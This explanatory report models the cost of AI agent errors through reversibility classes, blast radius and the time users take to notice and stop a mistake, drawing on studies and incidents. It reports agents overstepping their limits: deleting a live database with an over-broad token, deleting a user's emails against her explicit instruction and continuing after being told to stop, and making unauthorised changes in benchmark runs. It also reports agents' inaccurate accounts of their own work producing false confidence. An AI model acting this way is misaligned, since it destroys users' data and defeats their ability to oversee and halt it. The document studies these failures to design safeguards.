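| Someone edits the same line | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 |

A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. When the agent and someone else had changed the same line, the merge left the decision to a person. Restoring the entire saved original passed the usual test, which is an exact match with the original, but it destroyed later work in all eight cases where there was any.

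The same thing happened in SQLite, a widely used database program. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted both. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted. Adding a check for later changes prevented the deletion. Even when nobody had made later changes, deleting a table with automatically numbered rows left an empty internal table behind, which is why Waghmare and Sufi class table creation as compensable.

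Git, a version-control system, had a different gap. The registry lists an agent's commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history, as R1 because a "soft reset" takes the history back one step. This worked for ordinary commits. If the agent had committed during a merge, where Git combines two lines of work, the reset restored the files and the history but lost the markers recording that a merge was under way, so the next commit would not show that the two lines had been joined. If a colleague had committed since, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place.

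Preparation could also make an action easier to undo than its rating suggests. Waghmare and Sufi rate SQLite's general tool for changing data R4 because each change becomes permanent before the tool returns, so a later rollback command can't undo it. But when the test software had saved the old value first, it could restore that value without disturbing later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the software kept the newer value.

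An agent can't always tell from an action's name whether the action can be undone. For example, closing a browser tab may permanently delete an unsent draft.

| How the page kept the draft | Open the address again, any browser | Reopen the closed tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the closed tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
| Temporary storage for that tab | Lost | Recovered | Lost |
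| Saved on the computer at every change | Recovered | Recovered | Recovered |
| Saved once, after the first edit | First edit only | Recovered | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

An agent that closes the wrong tab in Firefox might lose nothing, but the same mistake in Safari could erase an hour of the user's writing. Waghmare and Sufi used a different method for Safari than for the other two browsers, so they don't attribute the difference to the browsers alone.

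These experiments can't show how often undos fail. Waghmare and Sufi chose cases to test particular claims, used only two or four versions of each, and never let two people write at the same time. But a single counterexample shows that a restoration claim needs a condition, such as "unless a merge is pending".

### A backup that failed

In autumn 2026 the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige* lost the finished edit of its entire second season. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, reports that unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, disputes this. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement.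 None of the reports describes a misread request.

Whoever deleted the edit, it couldn't be recovered because the backup hadn't worked, according to TV4's programme director. The raw footage survived, so the producers could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November into 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews's *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (2026).

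The deletion was R3 at best because there was no working backup and recovery took months of skilled work. With a working backup, restoring the data would have taken little more than the time needed to copy the files. Even when an undo command exists and the actor has full permission to use it, the saved state it needs can be missing or damaged, and people may not discover this until they try to restore the data.

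The formula for C needs a small change to allow for this. Let a be the chance that an undo works when the user notices in time. The repair term P(T ≤ W)·K then becomes

P(T ≤ W)·[a·K + (1 − a)·L].

Suppose restoring a season from backup costs $500 and cutting it again costs $200,000. If the backup works 99% of the time, a deletion that someone notices at once costs $2,495 on average. If it works 90% of the time, the average is $20,450. Making restoration free would save less than $500 in either case, so testing the backup is worth far more than making a faster copy.

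Waghmare and Sufi's rules include a similar precaution. A saved copy lets an agent treat an action as R1 only if the system confirms the copy before the call. If saving fails, the action returns to its original class. In the file experiment, the test software withheld the edit every time it had no copy. Confirming that a copy exists doesn't prove that it is complete or that restoring it will preserve later work.

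### What tool descriptions reveal

An agent needs a way to know the class of an action before taking it. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. Developers can attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads, may destroy something, or interacts with the outside world. According to the protocol, nobody should trust these hints unless they trust the source.

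Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their classes. They mapped read-only tools to R0 and other tools that reach the outside world to R4. They mapped the remaining tools to R3 if they were destructive and R1 if they were not. The resulting class differed from the one in the registry for 118 of the 481 tools with usable hints, or about a quarter. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33.

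Most of the agreement came from read-only tools. The two methods agreed on only 83 of the 178 comparable tools that the registry lists as changing something. Developers cannot declare a remedy or its price, so no combination of hints produces R2. A tool that books a refundable hotel room can therefore look the same as one that publishes a press release.

If the agent asks for approval from R2 upwards, the hints would lead it to ask about 41 tools that the registry labels safe enough to use without asking. The hints would also lead it to use 20 others without asking, including ten that the registry labels irreversible but the hints label read-only. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat these mismatches as errors in the hints, because the registry labels are drafts that they wrote with AI assistance.

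A review of those labels supports that caution. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The review was far from independent, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, he approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Waghmare and Sufi say that the match rate of about 51% doesn't measure accuracy. The sample also included all the R1 and R2 tools, which are rare in the registry and harder to classify than tools that only read.

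The disagreement was greatest for exact restoration. Of the 31 tools in the draft's R1 class, the review left one there and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Much of the difference came from assumptions about who might have seen the change and who could reverse it, which are two of the three conditions for R1. A tool's description can't settle either of them, because the answers depend on where someone installs the tool and who else uses the data. An estimate of C should therefore start from the actual folder, account or mailbox, with the tool's general label as a fallback. (Some software instead searches for an inverse action before each call.)

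### From a class to W, K and L

Each class tells the estimator where to look for the undo window W, the repair cost K and the lasting loss L.

For R0, there is nothing to restore, so K is the cost of asking again, though a lasting loss can still arise if the user relies on a wrong answer. For R1, K is usually small. W ends when the saved copy expires or an outsider sees the change, or sooner if later work makes a clean restoration impossible.

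For R2, W is how long the remedy remains available, such as a cancellation period. K includes the price of the remedy and any difference the user accepts. For R3, the other person's response time shortens the window, and K includes their work. They may also fail, which the factor a can represent. For R4, W is zero and L applies in every case, unless the estimator has already entered the loss under h₀.

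Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out "the old Henderson files", meaning some drafts, and the agent clears out the signed contracts instead. Replacing the contracts from scratch would cost $4,000. The time to notice the mistake follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days, no harm builds up in the meantime, and any undo within the undo window works. All the figures are invented.

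| Class | Situation | W | K | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The agent only lists the files it would delete | No limit | $2 | $2 |
| R1 | A recycle bin keeps the files for 30 days | 30 days | $5 | $204 |
| R2 | A records service sells certified copies for a year | 1 year | $150 | $150 |
| R3 | An administrator can restore a 30-day backup but takes two days to do it | 28 days | $200 | $431 |
| R4 | No other copy exists | 0 | None | $4,000 |

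The reading, the files and the stakes are the same in the last four rows, yet C ranges from $150 to $4,000. The class alone is a poor guide to C. Compensation is cheaper here than exact restoration, even though its repair cost is 30 times as high, because the recycle bin empties after 30 days. The 5% chance that the user notices too late accounts for $199 of exact restoration's $204. Keeping files in the bin for 60 days would cut that $204 to about $15.

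### The option to decide later

An irreversible action also does harm that is easy to miss when the user has no immediate need for what they lost. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. If people will know more about the land's value later, developing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher described this effect, which economists call quasi-option value, as "a reduction in net benefits from development" (quoted in Graham-Tomasi, 1985, *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*).

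A film-maker asks an agent to delete "the old versions", meaning duplicate files. The agent instead deletes the rough cuts of a finished film. Storing them would have cost $10 for this month and $50 for the rest of the year. There is an 8% chance that a client will ask for a new edit, in which case the cuts would be worth $500 after storage costs. The film-maker will know by the end of the month whether the client wants one.

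| Choice | Client asks (8%) | Client doesn't ask (92%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Keep for a month, then delete regardless | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Keep for the year regardless | $500 | $0 | $40 |
| Keep for a month, then decide | $500 | $50 | $86 |

The agent's mistake cost the film-maker $26. Deleting the cuts now is worth $60, but the film-maker could have waited for the client's answer, which is worth $86. Considering only fixed plans would make the mistake seem to have saved $10, because the best fixed plan for keeping the cuts is worth $50.

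The quasi-option value is the difference between deciding with the answer and following the best fixed plan after the first month:

E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]) = $86 − $50 = $36

Mäler and Fisher show in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* that this difference is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them and follow the fixed plan. For a simple case like this one, Graham-Tomasi gives another way to calculate the same figure, as the expected loss in the situations where the owner would reverse the decision if they could. Here that is 8% of the $450 difference between keeping and deleting, or $36. Deleting the cuts at once would make sense only if it saved more than $36 in the first month.

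In an estimate of L, the value of a lost item should include the choices the user could still have made with it. Adding quasi-option value separately would count those choices twice.

Even a small option value can change a decision. Mäler and Fisher describe a study of a national park in Thailand in which option value was 1.6% of the land's total value. Including it switched one of the four plots from development to preservation.

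The effect depends on being able to wait. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will permanently be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86. If the firm had to build now or never, it should build now. It should also build now if the factory cost less than $642, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. An agent with an urgent request faces the same trade-off, and it gains nothing by waiting if the user won't learn or say anything new in the meantime.

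Mäler and Fisher note that if an action can be reversed at no cost, the prospect of learning more later doesn't affect the decision. If reversal has a cost, the effect of that prospect on how much to do now depends on how the cost rises with the amount to be reversed. They find that when reversal might fail, as with an untested backup, it is best to do no more than would be right if reversal were certain to work, and to do less as the chance of failure grows. For an agent clearing a disk, that could mean archiving the files it is least sure about and deleting only those it knows the user can replace.

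## How far the effects reach

Deleting one file and deleting ten thousand can fall into the same reversibility class, but the losses are very different because the actions differ in blast radius. People use "blast radius" for at least three quantities, which can differ widely for the same action.

### Three measures of blast radius

A museum employee asks an agent to "cancel the Thursday tour", meaning this week's. The agent cancels the whole weekly series.

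- Permitted reach is everything the agent's permissions let it change. Here that is all 3,000 events in the museum's calendar.
- Direct reach is what this action changes, which is the 26 tours left in the series.
- Downstream reach is what follows when other people or systems act on the result. The ticketing system refunds 400 visitors, and two guides accept other work.

The employee did want to cancel one tour, so only the other 25 and their consequences count towards the error cost C.

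Security researchers often define an agent's reach as everything its permissions allow it to affect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes methods that count every resource a user or program can get to through its permissions. An administrator can work this out before the agent acts, but it usually overstates what one action will affect. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. A list of permissions can also miss indirect effects. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, or may influence other agents that have access.

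C is the total loss from direct and downstream reach. Permitted reach is not counted because it only limits how much a misreading could change directly.

Agents often go beyond a request when items are linked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 7.6% of runs such changes were visible outside the organisation. The rate of unauthorised changes was 9.4% for standalone items and 22.1% for items in a larger structure, such as a recurring series or an email thread. On ambiguous requests involving such structures, the models made a change without asking in 76.1% of runs. Every task contained a trap, so everyday rates are probably lower, and the test didn't measure how much harm the changes would do.

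### How many items an agent can change before someone stops it

When an agent works through items one after another, its direct reach is at most

**n = min(N, v·S)**

where N is the number of items within reach, v is the number it changes per second, and S is the number of seconds until someone stops it. S includes the time to notice the problem as well as the time to act. If the agent finishes first, N is the limit.

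In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds (Antipov, 2026, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*). The developer had asked the agent to update a "mirror", a copy of the project, and the agent wrote a script to clear out the old one. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, including 7,332 files in the old mirror. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and the developer's Reddit post is no longer online.

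A software fault in the script, which stemmed from a misreading of the environment, caused the deletion. The agent seems to have understood the request. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told it not to change the live files, and ten earlier tasks in the same project had gone well. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents misread requests, but it shows how much an agent can delete in under two minutes. A misread request that set off the same script would do the same damage.

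The script deleted about 539 files a second, 468 of them live. Nobody stopped it during its 103-second run, so it deleted everything in its path. If the live files were spread evenly through the run, stopping the script after 10 seconds would have limited the loss to about 4,680 live files, while stopping it after a minute would have saved only about 20,000.

Suppose instead that the script had to pause after every 50 deletions until a person or program had checked the result. If the check caught the error after the first wrong batch, at most 50 live files would have been lost, or 0.1% of the reported loss. The cap depends entirely on the check, because the script deletes 50 files in a tenth of a second. If each check has an independent chance d of catching the error, the average loss is at most 50/d files, or 250 files when d is 20%. The checks also slow down correct work. Clearing the 7,332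 files in the old mirror would take 147 batches, or about seven minutes at three seconds per check.

Assuming independence is optimistic here. A file reached through a junction has a path inside the mirror, so a check that looked only at file paths could have passed every batch. Counting the files left in the live project would have exposed the error in the first wrong batch.

### A database deleted with one call

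In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a testing environment. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token, which works like a password for software. Crane's team had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data without confirmation.

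In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the hosting company Railway's version of events, Abdelwahab writes that the token covered everything in the customer's account, "the maximum access possible". Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* notes that even a project token could delete live volumes, so PocketOS could not have created a token that could only change domains.

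One call deleted the whole volume, so there was no time to interrupt it, and n in the bound equaled N. A cap of 50 calls would have made no difference. A useful cap would need to count the records each command affects. The other options are to reduce N or delay the deletion. Railway now delays deletions made through this route for 48 hours, as its dashboard already did.

Reducing N means giving the agent less access. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes calculating permissions separately for each task, which is practical because an agent's task arrives as text that software can process. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, but if the software misreads the request the same way the agent does, it may grant the permissions that the wrong action needs.

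An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Crane's account instead suggests that the agent misread its environment, because it later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but nobody had asked this one to delete anything, so it was not choosing between two readings of a request. As with the deleted files, only the size of the loss is useful for estimating the harm from misread requests.

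Clearer examples of misread requests tend to be smaller. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in Git. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Deleting the shared branches could affect everyone on the project.

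*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes an error of scope that the user approved. Gaubert made a clear request to remove one stale worktree (a separate working folder for a branch). He then approved the agent's clean-up suggestion without checking it properly, and within thirty seconds the agent had removed all 29 active worktrees, along with their unsaved changes.

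Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 76, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example deleting files that the user wanted to archive. In 50, it understood the task but went too far, for example deleting all of a project's code when told to delete only the files it had created. Of the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so the share is probably lower for ordinary errors, but the project folder is still a poor default for N.

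### How cost grows with the number of items

Repair costs can grow more slowly than the number of items affected, while harm can grow faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent misreads a request and closes the wrong customer accounts, and each customer gets an email about it. Reopening an account by hand costs $4, but restoring all of them from a saved copy costs $300, however many there are. Each email does $20 of harm to the customer relationship. If more than 100 customers are affected, the local news covers the story and the company loses another $50,000 of business.

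| Accounts closed | Cheapest repair | Harm | Total | Total per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $20 | $24 | $24 |
| 50 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $24 |
| 200 | $300 | $54,000 | $54,300 | $272 |
| 5,000 | $300 | $150,000 | $150,300 | $30 |

Beyond 75 accounts, the repair cost stops growing because one restore fixes everything. The harm jumps when the error becomes public and then grows steadily again. Multiplying the cost of one wrong closure by 200 would give $4,800, less than a tenth of the true total.

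A single restore may fix the direct damage but not its downstream effects. PocketOS first went back to a three-month-old backup. Rental firms had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, two days after the deletion according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. By then, each firm had done emergency work, and the amount of such work grows with the number of firms.

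An action can also make repair impossible if it damages the backups. The script that deleted the 48,218 files also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. A cost estimate will be too low if it treats the original and its backup as separate safeguards when one action can destroy both.

### Later steps and other users

In a long task, one misreading can affect many actions. An agent preparing a sales report might take "last quarter" to mean the past three months, when the user meant the last financial quarter. Every table, chart and recommendation built on those dates would be wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how early assumptions persist in an agent's plans and intermediate files, so the final result can be internally consistent but wrong.

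If the misreading happens at step k of a task with m steps, and a share s of the later steps depends on it, the expected number of affected steps is

1 + s(m − k).

In a 20-step task where 80% of later steps depend on the misread point, a misreading at step 2 affects about 15 steps, while one at step 15 affects about 5. Checking the dates early is therefore more valuable than checking them late, even though the ambiguity is the same.

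*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors of all kinds cluster in long tasks. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may arise because hard tasks produce more errors throughout, rather than because one error causes the next. But when language models classified the mistakes, the share that were new rather than inherited from earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Misreadings may spread further than these figures suggest, because each later step can be a sensible move towards the wrong goal.

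The same misreading can also repeat across users. Suppose 1,000 people ask a booking agent for a table "next Friday", and each wrong booking costs $30. If the agent has an independent 2% chance of misreading each request, it will make 20 wrong bookings on average, for an expected loss of $600. Both figures are the same if there is instead a 2% chance that a software update makes the agent misread every request. But independent errors will almost never produce more than 40 wrong bookings, while a faulty update would produce 1,000. If more than 100 wrong bookings would also cost the provider $50,000 in bad publicity, the expected loss from the shared misreading rises to $1,600.

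Each customer still loses $30 per wrong booking, so an estimate made for one request doesn't include the extra cost, and the provider has to add it up across requests. Different models may even share a weakness. The 76.1% rate in *Task Success Is Not Enough* is an average over 11 models, so most of them must have acted without asking on many of the same tasks, although they may not have chosen the same wrong item.

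### Measuring reach before acting

Direct reach is often easy to measure in advance. A database can count the records that match a condition before changing them, and many commands offer a dry run, which lists the intended changes without making them. A count is most useful when the possible readings would affect different numbers of items. The message "This will cancel 26 tours" would alert the museum employee, who expected to cancel one. A count wouldn't help a user whose agent had picked the wrong Sam, because both readings have one recipient.

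Tool developers can supply some of this information. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool declares which data it touches and what type of effect it has, so an agent can check both before making a call. Like MCP hints, these declarations are only as reliable as their source.

The text of a command can hide its effects, so some systems report the effects instead. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to run a database migration. The agent's command matches the request exactly, but it also drops three tables. An effects report shows the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which gives the approver a reason to block the command. The agent then backs up the database and runs only the migration script. The reports did not slow approval, which took a median of 3.2 seconds with them and 3.3 seconds without them.

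Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the agent work normally but holds its changes back until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents judged the changes consistent with the goal, but the user could still reject them. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS blocks sensitive reads until the user allows them.

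A preview misses effects outside the system that produces it. In *Auto deleted files*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, FinDevAI reports that an agent deleted 900 of a project's 1,024 files and that the deletions then spread to the live server through GitHub, a site that hosts Git projects. Nobody has verified the report, but many projects update their servers automatically this way. A dry run of the file deletion would list the 900 files but not the website that depends on them. An agent can also bypass a preview. Railway already let users review changes before they took effect, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database called an older interface that had no such step.

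An accurate preview helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Most of those actions are presumably fine, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad ones get through, but it does mean that users get into the habit of approving. If the agent asks for approval only when an action would affect more items than the request suggests, and includes the number in the prompt, users have fewer decisions to make and better information for each.

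## How soon the user notices and corrects the error

The noticing time T ends when the user recognises an action as wrong, but the harm often continues after that. The full delay between a wrong action and its correction has four stages:

- Seeing the result. The agent may be working in the background, or the effect may appear somewhere the user rarely looks.
- Recognising it as wrong. A user can look straight at a wrong result and accept it.
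- Finding the cause. The user has to trace the problem back to the agent's action, and ideally to the words the agent misread.
- Stopping or correcting the agent. The user needs a control that works and has to be able to reach it.

The first two stages make up T. If D is the time taken by the other two, the running harm lasts for T + D, and an undo works only if T + D fits within the undo window. The formula for the error cost becomes

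**C = h₀ + r·E[min(T + D, H)] + P(T + D ≤ W)·K + P(T + D > W)·L**

Suppose a bakery owner asks an agent to pause "the Saturday order", meaning one café's standing order, and the agent turns off online ordering altogether. The bakery loses $60 of sales an hour. Three hours later the owner sees a short order list and assumes business is slow. Two hours after that, a customer phones to complain about the website. The owner takes 30 minutes to trace the fault to the agent and 10 minutes to reverse the change. T is five hours and D is 40 minutes, so the running harm is $340, of which $40 comes after the owner notices.

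### An error noticed but not stopped

A user can also notice an error quickly but struggle to correct it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, watched an agent called OpenClaw delete email from her inbox and couldn't stop it. In her account, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The same workflow had gone well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and she believes it lost her instruction when it did.

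Yue had clearly told the agent to wait, so it breached her instruction rather than misreading it when it deleted her emails. The case doesn't show how often agents misread requests, but it does show that a user can notice an error without being able to stop it immediately. Yue's screenshots, described by Krebs on Security (2026), show her ordering the agent to stop by instant message. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the agent carried on and she had to run to the computer it was working on. She ended the deletions by killing the agent's processes there. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*.

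Nobody has published the timings, but an invented example shows why it matters to separate the time taken to notice an error from the time taken to stop it. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second, the user notices after 10 seconds, and reaching the computer takes another 90, by which time 200 emails are gone. Halving the time to notice would save 10 emails and halving the time to respond would save 90, so in this example a stop button on the user's phone would help much more than an earlier alert.

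Yue's case is one of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues drew from two public databases and sorted into 12 kinds of failure. They also coded how much the agent did on its own. In low-autonomy incidents, the user took part at each step. In high-autonomy incidents, the agent led and the user mainly delegated, approved or observed. Four of the 12 kinds concern what happens after an error, and an incident can count under more than one kind.

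| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it in time | 6 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, and failed | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected could not undo the harm or get a remedy | 22 | 20 |

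A lack of time to intervene appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and about 1% of the others. The nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database, one of the 54, fits this pattern. But the databases contain what journalists and users chose to report, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The first row is probably the least complete, because people can't report errors they never notice.

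Failed attempts to stop an agent can be expensive even when each action is small. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot couldn't recover the cost of the visits already under way.

Wang and colleagues observe that users who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, for example through a second device or an administrator. A "stop" typed into the chat reaches the agent as another message, which it may not process in time or may not obey. An estimate of D should therefore use the time it takes to reach a control that ends the process or cuts off the agent's access. If only an administrator has that control, D includes the wait for the administrator.

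### Seeing a result and recognising it as wrong

Users sometimes can't notice an error until the agent has already made it. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to clean up a desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing. The user discovered the error when a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Wang and colleagues cite this as a case where the agent misread an ordinary request and the user could have caught the mistake if given the chance.

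Users may not recognise an error even when they see the result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

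Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants did check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
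|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in all. The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example might not. In five tasks the participant had evidence of the defect on screen but didn't realize what it meant.

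Whether participants noticed a defect depended heavily on its type. They caught the refund error in 9 of 12 tasks, but only 1 of 12 caught code that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5 for both. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects and self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though this doesn't prove that spending more time leads to finding more defects, since fixing a defect also takes time.

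Participants had to deal with visible failures because they couldn't move on until the checks passed, although Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how many of these defects participants fixed correctly. A visible failure may also make people briefly more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

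The written brief settled what the code should do, so all these defects were faulty work, not misreadings. Users might recognise a misreading more easily, since they know what they meant and don't have to learn it from someone else's brief. But the participants knew they were in a study and had been warned about the checks, so they had more reason to look closely than a user at home with a plausible result. The overall rate of 39% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often people catch misreadings, though it is still a good reason not to assume that they nearly always do.

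The results also cast doubt on the exponential noticing times in the earlier examples. If a user either catches an error on delivery or accepts the result and moves on, T has a cluster of very short values and a long tail. Suppose users catch 40% of errors at once and take an average of 10 days, exponentially distributed, to notice the rest. The overall average is six days. A single exponential distribution with the same average gives quite different answers:

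| | Catch at once or much later | Single exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed within 1 day | 45.7% | 15.4% |
| Still unnoticed after 30 days | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Expected lasting loss, if L = $4,000 and W = 30 days | $119 | $27 |

The single exponential underestimates the chance that the user catches the error within a short undo window and overestimates it for a long one. When considering T, someone estimating C should therefore ask how likely the user is to catch the error on first sight and what would reveal it later if they don't.

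### Faster checking without better checking

Agents that browse the web often show a log of their steps so that users can check their work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well this works with Magentic-UI, a browser agent. They first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer.

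In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three users noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two users noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. This assumption is one of the closest errors in these studies to a misreading, because the agent filled in a detail missing from the request.

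Many participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else and review its work later. This lengthens the first stage and can also lengthen the third. One participant said it was hard to go back after missing the point where something happened.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. A reasonable process doesn't rule out a misreading, because an agent can take reasonable steps towards the wrong goal.

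The final experiment compared the ordinary log with a new interface built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Another 12 people each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge a wrong answer correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| All judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

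Participants found errors about 15% faster with the new interface, but the study had so few people that the true effect on speed could be zero. They also made two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, and that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

People did feel more confident, however, when they missed an error. The researchers had written the requirement list by hand from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. They suggest that the ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. An automatic version would have the same weakness if it relied on the agent's account.

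Saving 41 seconds has little effect on the cost of most errors. If an error does $40 of harm an hour, the time saved is worth about 46 cents. Those seconds could matter a great deal if the undo window is a minute long, but a user who takes about four minutes to judge an answer would usually miss that window. Catching a larger share of errors would reduce the lasting loss, which is usually the bigger part of C. Higher confidence might increase that loss, because a user who feels sure has less reason to look again.

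### Severe errors that are hard to notice

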